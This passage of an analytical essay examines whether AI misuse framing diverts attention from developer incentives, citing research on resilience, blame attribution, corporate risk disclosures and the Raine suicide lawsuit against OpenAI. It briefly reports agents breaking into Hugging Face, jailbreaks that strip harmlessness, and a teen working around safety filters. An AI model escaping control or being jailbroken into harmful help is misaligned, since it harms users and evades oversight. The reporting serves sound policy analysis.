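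They also worry that restrictions could weaken defenders, who can use the same models. Google, for instance, already uses language models to help test open-source programs. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had the advantage of better access to their own systems. During the transition, though, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping and search websites.

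Restrictions may also fail suddenly. Kapoor and Narayanan compare them with the controls on nuclear weapons, which were expensive but at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to control more and more of what researchers and companies publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on those controls would have few other defences.

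Kapoor and Narayanan would fund AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws. They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures help regardless of where an attacker got the information. Stronger public health systems would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

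Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for fraud and ordinary cybercrime, where people can filter out most attacks or recover from them. It is weaker for biological weapons. They argue that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work when the attacker uses AI. But if AI gave many more people the necessary skills, those defences would have to stop many more attempts, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

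*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from September 2026, revises some earlier views in response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. It says those views were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. It now considers it plausible that attackers will gain the advantage. It also argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do, which puts more weight on developer incentives than the original AI-as-Normal-Technology argument did.

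But they still hold that neither alignment nor control (limits on an AI system from outside the model) helps against malicious users. This claim is too strong, since they accept in their 2025 essay that refusals can deter casual offenders. A safeguard that stops only careless criminals can still prevent a lot of harm if most criminals are careless.

### Why societies neglect resilience

In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why governments and companies haven't already invested in resilience if it is so useful. Pandemics are their main example. In 2019 a body convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never acted on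 most of them. Even after Covid-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparation.

Cybersecurity is in a worse position, in their view, because its specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Markets have kept the losses from everyday attacks manageable, but they price rare disasters and harm to third parties badly. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has warned that losses from cyberattacks could far exceed what insurers can absorb, and excludes severe state-backed attacks from its cover.

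Anderson and Moore had described part of the reason 20 years earlier. A fire usually damages one building, so an insurer can pay for it out of other customers' premiums. But many companies run the same software, and an attack on it may hit them all at once. Insurers therefore have to charge more, and fewer companies buy cover.

Some damage is also too gradual to alarm anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor mention chatbots, which speed up the decline of journalism by sending far fewer readers to news websites than search engines do. People get used to a slow decline because it is always there, unlike pandemics, which they forget about because they are rare.

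Kapoor and Narayanan also give a political reason in their earlier 2026 essay. Resilience requires legislators, several government agencies and thousands of organisations to act together, which is difficult in the United States. Restricting AI companies may require only a presidential decision, and it places the burden on the companies that create the risk.

This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their proposal. If voters and markets reliably neglect preparation, a plan that depends on them may come too late. A government can find the few frontier developers much more easily than it can change every hospital's budget. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that better policymaking would also help with later technologies, and that restrictions would need constant renewal. Neglect isn't inevitable, since societies pay for some prevention, such as fire codes.

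The two approaches can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short term. But the extra time does little good if hospitals don't use it to fix their systems, so how much a developer's safeguards help depends partly on the incentives of the people they are meant to protect.

### Obedient models and misuse

Developers can also make misuse easier when they try to make their models safer by reducing misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a badly aligned future AGI would be hard to use for a crime, because a criminal couldn't rely on it to carry out his plan. A system that faithfully does what its users want is more useful to everyone, including people who want to do harm.

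They find the same trade-off in current techniques. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but jailbreaks and further training can remove just the harmlessness. A criminal then has a helpful, honest model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations, can likewise make a model more or less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so mainly developers, people who steal the weights and users of open-weight models can use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the most straightforward danger is misuse by the developers themselves or by a government that coerces them.

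The trade-off isn't inevitable. An AI system that served the interests of everyone it affected, not just its user, would have no reason to help a criminal. Research that makes a model's behaviour more stable under hostile prompts could also reduce misuse without making the model more obedient to criminals. But partial success could be worse than failure if it made a model controllable enough to carry out an attacker's plan while leaving it easy to manipulate into doing so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusions speculative and examine only a few techniques.

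Customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask, so developers have a reason to make models obedient even if this weakens the models' protections. Scandals, regulation and liability discourage developers from weakening them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore look for "uniform improvements", changes that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Their main example is less racing between developers, which would leave more time for safety work of every kind. They also suggest independent risk assessments, clearer liability and checks on customers' identities.

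The claim about racing is plausible, and it fits the safeguard model, in which a developer chooses strong safeguards only if they don't drive too many customers to rivals. But it rests more on theory than on measurement. There may also be exceptions, since slower development could delay the tools that defenders need. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves consider the effect of releasing model weights uncertain. Releasing them lets more people misuse a model, but it also helps independent safety researchers and could prevent a few people from gaining too much power.

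### Attackers whom no safeguard stops

Developers' incentives matter for misuse only if safeguards can help prevent it. Safeguards can do little about a state that has trained its own model or a criminal group running an open-weight model on its own computers.

Suppose attackers like these cause another $200 million in harm each year, whatever the developer does. The developer's choices are the same as before, but moving from no safeguards to strong ones now reduces total harm from $300 million to $205 million, a cut of less than a third, compared with 95% before. Most of the remaining harm would depend on defenders' incentives. If no affordable defence worked either, governments would have to rely on police, intelligence work and deterrence, and the misuse framing would be the more useful one.

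Researchers could find out how common such attackers are by tracking attacks after a developer strengthens its safeguards. If the total number of successful attacks falls, the developer's earlier choices had contributed to the harm. If the same attackers succeed with other models, the incentives of the whole market matter more than those of one company. If they continue to succeed with the same model, the new safeguards made little difference. Researchers would need records from several developers and the police, and would have to allow for changes in defences over the same period.

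Existing cases suggest that some attackers would give up more readily than others. The well-resourced group that used Claude for espionage could probably have continued in some form without it. A fraudster who uses only cheap, easy methods has fewer alternatives and is more likely to give up if a developer or a bank makes the crime unprofitable.

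## Does attention to misuse take attention away from developer incentives?

Anyone who wants less misuse has a reason to ask what developers gain from weak safeguards, but critics of the misuse framing think people rarely ask this. In their view, talk of criminals and terrorists uses up attention that legislators, journalists and funders might otherwise give to developers. Researchers have so far tested only parts of the claim that attention to one risk reduces attention to another.

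The complaint began as an objection to talk of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) brings the objection closer to developer incentives by arguing that debates about an AI system escaping human control push aside questions about who owns the data, who holds power in the industry and who profits.

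The claim about misuse is based on this argument, but misuse differs from an AI takeover. Criminal use of chatbots is a present danger, while a takeover is hypothetical. A company has usually given the criminal access to the chatbot, so discussing the crime may draw attention to that company more easily than discussing a takeover, where the AI system has no obvious supplier.

### Four premises

The claim that attention to misuse takes attention away from developer incentives depends on four premises: attention is limited, misuse takes a share of it, that share comes from developer incentives rather than from other topics, and talking about misuse doesn't itself lead people to ask about incentives.

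Suppose a legislative committee holds 20 hearings a year: four on the misuse of AI, four on the incentives of AI developers, and 12 on other subjects, such as transport. After a serious cyberattack, it holds 10 on misuse and still holds 20 in total. If it makes room by cutting all its other hearings proportionally, including those on incentives, the number on incentives falls from 4 to 2.5. If it cuts only from the 12 on subjects such as transport, the number on incentives stays at 4.

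The committee may also discuss incentives during the misuse hearings, by asking why the developer's safeguards were weak. Suppose it spends a quarter of each misuse hearing on that. Before the attack, incentives got the equivalent of five hearings (four of their own, plus a quarter of the four on misuse). Afterwards they still get five (2.5 of their own, plus a quarter of the 10 on misuse). If the committee spends less than a quarter of each misuse hearing on incentives, they lose attention overall, and if it spends more, they gain. The claim can therefore be false even when attention is strictly limited.

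### Does one worry crowd out another?

The closest large experiments concern extinction rather than misuse. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

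Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table gives the estimated effects of reading the existential headlines. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no estimate.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
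| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Belief in immediate harm mostly rose too, though it should have fallen if worrying about one harm reduces worry about the other. Only in Study 1 did that increase remain statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

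The only result that favours displacement is the 0.42 fall in Study 2 in how serious people thought the impact of immediate harm would be. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051), and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a small displacement effect is still possible there, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, which might explain some of the difference.

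These are good experiments with preregistered hypotheses. But they compared extinction with present harms, and participants never had to weigh misuse against developer incentives. The present harms include misuse, since Hoes and Gilardi count deepfake pornography and misinformation as immediate risks, along with bias.

They also measured stated concern, which isn't limited the way a legislature's time is. A participant can rate every risk 10 out of 10. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and about support for AI policies, which are closer to political action, but the article's main text reports only the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

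### From opinions to laws and budgets

Arvind Narayanan, who argues for resilience against misuse, once believed that talk of extinction was a distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him admitting that he was wrong and saying he had changed his mind more than a year before the Zurich results appeared. He distinguishes individuals' opinions from the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy, and thinks that one concern hasn't displaced the other among the coalitions either. He gives President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example, and thinks campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have benefited from each other since then, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

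The essay that quotes him argues that people who learn a new reason to fear a technology usually become more worried about it in other ways too. It allows for exceptions, since politicians may have time for only one problem and the remedy for one danger can make another worse. It also claims that campaigns about AI ethics made the word "safety" so unpopular in Washington that warnings about extinction became harder to deliver. If that is right, one set of concerns can damage another in politics, even if it doesn't in a survey. A reader commented on the essay that even if talk of extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms, talk of present harms could still reduce concern about extinction.

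Other writers expect displacement mainly in institutions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk shape agendas, funding and regulation by building a particular view of risk and responsibility into government. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Zurich experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but treats the question as open for agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

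Attention is clearly scarcer in a legislature or a grant-making foundation than for someone filling in a survey, so the premise of limited attention is most plausible in the settings researchers have measured least. Some informal evidence suggests that attention to misuse and attention to developer incentives can rise together. In autumn 2026, the companies that were issuing increasingly alarming warnings about their models also called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or coordinate a slowdown, which made race dynamics a public topic. But one episode can't show whether attention to danger caused the attention to race dynamics, or whether incentives would have received even more attention without it.

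### Whom people blame in a story about misuse

If a crime makes people think only of the criminal, more attention to misuse will do little for the study of developer incentives. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tests how people assign blame in short fictional stories where a user and an AI system are involved in hacking bank accounts. Between 50 and 60 people read each version.

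In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking the accounts, which is misuse. On average, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. In another version, the user told the AI only to make money, and the AI chose hacking. The user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Participants rated only the user and the AI, so they could not blame the company that made the system.

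When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants judged it to be an important cause of the crime, despite its distance from it. Including the developer reduced how much they attributed the crime to the user, but not how much they attributed it to the AI. This partly supports the critics, since people who read a story with only a user and an AI have nobody else to blame. But it also suggests that mentioning the developer is a simple remedy, because people readily consider it when the story includes it.

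*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found something similar in a study of AI systems that set priorities for medical treatment. Participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgments blamed the developer more. The difference was tiny, accounting for about 1% of the variation, and these participants may already have been more inclined to blame people.

Changing the grammar seems to matter less than adding a character. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), American participants read seven or eight pages about AI that either described the systems in human terms or avoided doing so. In one version, for example, recommendation systems were "strongly influencing" what people buy, while in the other, companies used the systems to influence people. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the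 developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

The wording made little or no difference to their views on responsibility or anything else. Hou and colleagues analysed 815 responses, including those of a separate group of 97 people who read articles about AI's dangers. That group's views did shift, so the method could detect a change. The wording's lack of a clear effect counts against the idea that phrases such as "the AI decided" quickly make people forget the company. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could still build up over years of reading such phrases.

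Crime reports may also hide causes because they usually describe one event and one victim, a form researchers call episodic framing. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people imagine how a distant policy risk could affect their own lives. The stories made consequences concrete but sometimes left institutions and policy causes abstract. In 13% of the responses about how the exercise had failed, participants described thinking about a personal predicament instead of science funding, the policy in question. According to earlier research cited in the paper, overly episodic stories may not change attitudes towards systems, and stories change social attitudes best when they stay connected to typical causes. A report about a hacked hospital could leave readers thinking about the hacker unless it also explains why access to the model was so cheap.

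Fear of AI can nevertheless lead to pressure on AI companies. In the American survey data used in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some kinds of it. People who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation. The survey can't establish causes, but suggests that the source of a misuse warning could matter. A warning from the police might make readers want stricter rules for developers, while the same warning from a developer, presented as proof of its vigilance, might make them think rules are unnecessary.

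### What specialists think about both

AI risk specialists have heard a lot about misuse, so their views are a useful check on whether attention to misuse reduces interest in developer incentives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

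| Risk | Chance if existing practices continue (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, and "competitive dynamics" covers developers and states that race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. The experts gave both an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. "Dangerous capabilities", which covers both misuse and AI systems acting on their own, came first at 21.5%, but the intervals overlap so much that the order of the three risks is uncertain.

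The mitigations column gives estimates for a scenario in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the estimate for competition falls by more than half, and the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks falls by a little over two-fifths. This is unexpected if structural risks are especially hard to reduce. But the researchers described the scenario in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a treaty between governments and another a voluntary code. They also didn't ask the experts which measures would work.

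When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, a misuse risk, and 23.5% included power centralisation, a structural risk. Because they could choose only three, they had to prioritise some risks over others, which rating scales don't require.

The responsibility ratings are stronger evidence against the fourth premise. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, including malicious use. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about the same, while users were rated at most moderately responsible. One expert drew a comparison to social media, where people are responsible for the misinformation they share but the platforms "should bear the brunt of our concern".

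However, the survey's respondents may be unusual, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than other experts do, and each person estimated the chances only for risks they knew well. "Responsibility" also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and whose behaviour contributes to the harm, so a developer could score highly because it has the best engineers, even if its incentives had nothing to do with the harm. The survey also did not measure whether thinking about misuse left anyone less time to think about competition.

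### What large companies mention

The gap between misuse and incentives is much wider in company documents. In *Unmitigated?*, a companion to the Delphi study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The companies were the top 100 by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and people checked the results.

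| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 0% |

About a third of the 100 companies acknowledged no AI risks. The others didn't mention risks more often when experts considered them more severe. The correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, on a scale from −1 (companies mentioned the worst risks least) to 1 (they mentioned them most). Its 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

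Two kinds of misuse were among the risks that companies mentioned most, while competition and concentrated power were mentioned least. This doesn't show that attention to misuse caused the gap. The most mentioned risk was discrimination, which usually involves no malicious user. Disinformation, which is a kind of misuse, was mentioned much less than fraud. And because none of the 100 companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, there is no way to check whether the companies that wrote most about misuse wrote less about competition.

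Saeri and colleagues' simpler explanation is that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to other people. A bank loses money to fraud and can be sued for discrimination, but it has no obvious losses if a few AI companies become very powerful. A company that hopes to be one of them has even less reason to call this a risk. If this explanation is right, these documents would leave out the incentives of developers and other companies even if nobody had ever mentioned misuse.

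The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed companies when the researchers drew it in December 2025. It includes 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100, such as Alphabet and Meta. These developers acknowledged more risks than other companies did, but only two mentioned misalignment, while 11 mentioned discrimination. Annual reports are also a poor measure of what managers discuss in private, since lawyers and investors influence what goes into them.

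### Risks that developers leave out

Frontier developers' safety documents are more informative, because they list the dangers a company has promised to track. In the Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, the risk researcher Andrew Maynard compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He calls a risk an "orphan" when it matters to society but nobody has taken charge of it.

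His main example is persuasion, the use of AI to change people's beliefs. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four dangers to track, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The revised framework covered only severe harms, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its investigations of misuse, neither of which had published thresholds.

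In May 2026 OpenAI listed much of the same danger again, now called "harmful manipulation", in a separate document written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, but regulators now influenced the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and the risks regulators select for it.

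Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks a company keeps in its own framework: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm would be, whether auditors could check its work, and how much acting on the risk would put it at a disadvantage to competitors. Pressure from rivals would probably fail at least three of them. A company can't easily measure how much a rival's launch shortened its own testing, an auditor would struggle to verify the answer, and slowing down could lose the company customers. A company can omit this pressure without hiding anything. Google DeepMind, for instance, said openly that its safety plan left structural risks to others.

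This account makes the displacement claim less necessary to explain why developer incentives are left out. Persuasion includes influence operations and election interference, which are misuse, and OpenAI still dropped it from the framework. Concern about misuse didn't keep this hard-to-measure risk in the framework, so it may not be what keeps incentives out either. The history also suggests that laws can change what developers write about, although it is only one case, and OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory.

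Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote an earlier version of Maynard's account, which he then rewrote himself over three days. Anthropic is one of the four companies he examines, so readers might want to check his comparison against the original documents, which are public and show their dates.

### Do companies divert attention on purpose?

Some critics think that AI companies talk about danger because it suits them. The Contrarian, an American political publication, describes superintelligent AI as the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to accept it. It argues that OpenAI presented the break-in at Hugging Face as the discovery of a mysterious creature, when it should have explained why it had built a weapon and switched off the safety lock. Salon similarly complains that AI companies take credit for what their models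 do well, but talk about AI as a force of nature when discussing hacks and crimes.

Both are writing about AI that acts on its own. In a case of misuse, the user would take the blame, and OpenAI has argued in court that a user's misuse was to blame for a harm. Warning about misuse could also be good for business. Salon gives the example of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in the summer of 2026 warned energy utilities about an AI attack on the power grid while offering them OpenAI products that might help them withstand it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that regulation may also benefit established developers by protecting them from smaller rivals through licences, computing thresholds and expensive compliance procedures, depending on how governments design these measures.

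The blog Astral Codex Ten replies that all these stories about companies' motives are "clearly false", because many people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares.

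The heads of the companies also held these views before they had AI companies to promote. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Elon Musk warned about AI in 2014, before he founded an AI company. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI.

This is convincing evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It doesn't settle whether they displace attention, because a sincere warning can distract as much as a cynical one. A company can also profit from a warning it believes. The Contrarian accepts that many people sincerely believe the warnings, and argues that their fears became the industry's standard view partly because they were convenient. Testing that would require finding out whether companies repeat and fund convenient warnings more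 than inconvenient ones, which Amodei's beliefs in 2013 can't show.

But the same history also contains evidence against displacement. In a 2017 interview that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Amodei already worried about how to get a growing number of AI organisations to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of developers to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of an internal argument, but it shows that concern about dangerous AI led at least some people directly to the question of incentives.

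### A study that would settle the question

An experiment could use a single crime, such as the attack on the hospital's records. One group would read about the attacker and how the police traced him. A second would read about why the developer sold access so cheaply and checked its customers so poorly. A third would read both accounts, and a control group would read about something unrelated.

Each participant would then divide 100 hours of a committee's time among catching criminals, improving safeguards, changing developers' incentives, and subjects unrelated to AI. The fixed total would keep participants from calling everything urgent. If the people who read about the attacker gave fewer hours to incentives than the control group did, attention to misuse would have displaced attention to incentives. If they took the time from unrelated subjects instead, the third premise would be false.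 If they gave incentives more hours than the control group did, the whole claim would be false.

The experiment would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-hour difference, if people's answers typically differed from the average by about 20 hours. Researchers should also ask participants again a month later, since an effect that disappears by the next morning would have little influence on policy.

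Studying institutions would take longer. Researchers could collect several years of hearings, bills, research grants and news reports, and record how much of each dealt with attackers, with safeguards, and with why safeguards were weak. They could then compare the months before and after major misuse incidents, using legislatures in countries where the incident received little coverage as controls. The amount of attention to incentives would matter more than its share, because the share can fall when AI as a whole gets more attention, even if the amount doesn't.

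Companies choose when to announce the misuse they have found, and may do so when they want new rules or new customers. Researchers would therefore do better to study incidents that victims or the police made public. They could also compare equally serious incidents that reporters covered differently. Attention to developer incentives might fall when the coverage is all about the attacker, but hold steady when reporters also ask about the developer. If so, journalists could prevent the drop by asking about the developer, without writing less about misuse.

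## Who is held responsible: the user, the developer or no one

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had died by suicide that spring after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. Adam's parents blame the chatbot's design, while OpenAI says that his "misuse" contributed to the harm. A court that hears the case has to consider both the developer's role and the user's, although a journalist writing about misuse can leave the developer out.

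The parents' *First Amended Complaint* contains seven legal claims, including design defect, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, and that ChatGPT built a relationship with Adam while drawing him away from people who could support him. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they also accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and flattery. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI finished rolling out the especially flattering update that it later withdrew, so the case concerns earlier versions of the model.

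OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer of November 25, 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI also said that he had described risk factors from years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people ignored his requests for help. The Decoder reported the company's argument that he had deliberately worked around its safety filters. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

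OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted selected parts of the chats and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. *From murders to suicides*, a November 2026 overview in Hindustan Times, mentions no verdict or settlement in the case.

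### What the Raines have to prove

The Raines make both strict liability and negligence claims about the product. A company pays for harm from a defective product under strict liability even if it was careful, but under negligence only if it was careless.

Strict liability applies to products but not services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how far an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, resolved whether chatbots are products. The National Law Review reports that the judge found that the chatbot was a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for defendants, describes the question as still open. The judge ruled before trial, when the only question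 was whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

In California, a plaintiff can show a design defect in either of two ways. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. Under this second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

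A language model is hard to judge this way because nobody can trace an answer to a particular line of code. But the Raines can point to broader design choices, such as whether the chatbot ends a dangerous conversation or alerts a parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts after the Raines sued. In California, plaintiffs can generally use such later changes as evidence in a strict liability claim, but not to prove negligence.

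Failure to warn is a separate claim from defective design, because a product can have the best feasible design and still carry a danger that the company knew or could have known about and didn't disclose. The Raines allege that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq predicts that such claims will become more important in AI cases, partly because courts can decide them without treating every claim as an attack on speech. But they may change developer incentives less than design claims do, since a warning is usually much cheaper than a new design.

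The family also has to show causation, which is where OpenAI has its strongest defense. Adam's earlier difficulties may have contributed to his death regardless of what the chatbot did. But in California the Raines generally need to prove only that a defect in ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not that it was the sole cause.

### When misuse is a defence

In product law, "misuse" covers any use that the maker didn't intend, even if the user meant no harm to anyone else. Most writing about AI risk uses the word more narrowly. A teenager in distress is very different from the criminals and terrorists whom safety plans are designed to stop, but he may still meet Shah and colleagues' condition that a misuser acts against the developer's intent.

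Unintended use doesn't automatically excuse the maker. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, and a company that sells chairs should expect this. If a chair collapses, the company can't escape liability just by saying that nobody should have stood on it. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and the company has to prove this.

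In its answer, OpenAI attributes the harm to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The claim that the use was unforeseeable matters most, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's other arguments. OpenAI's rule against asking for advice about self-harm suggests that it expected some people to ask. The 100 referrals are evidence of care, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger. The terms are also less binding on a 16-year-old, because minors in California can generally cancel contracts.

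Even if the harm was foreseeable, the Raines still have to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect contributed to the death. Knife makers, for example, know that some customers will stab people, but they usually aren't liable because a knife has to cut to be useful.

Foreseeable misuse can also reduce what a company pays. If a jury sets damages at $10 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the user and 70% to the developer, the developer pays $7 million. In the safeguard model described earlier, a developer that bears 70% of the harm still chooses only basic safeguards. If the user is young, the jury would also have to consider how much care to expect from someone of that age.

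### When the user harms someone else

A developer has a better argument when a user conceals a plan to commit a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. According to Hindustan Times, one victim's family alleges that the chatbot either failed to connect the warning signs or was never designed to recognise the threat. The dispute is partly about how specific the warning has to be. OpenAI could foresee that some user would plan violence, but this doesn't mean it could have identified this one.

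A direct warning makes that defence much weaker. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May. If OpenAI had restored the account and the man had used it to threaten her, the company could hardly have called the threats unforeseeable.

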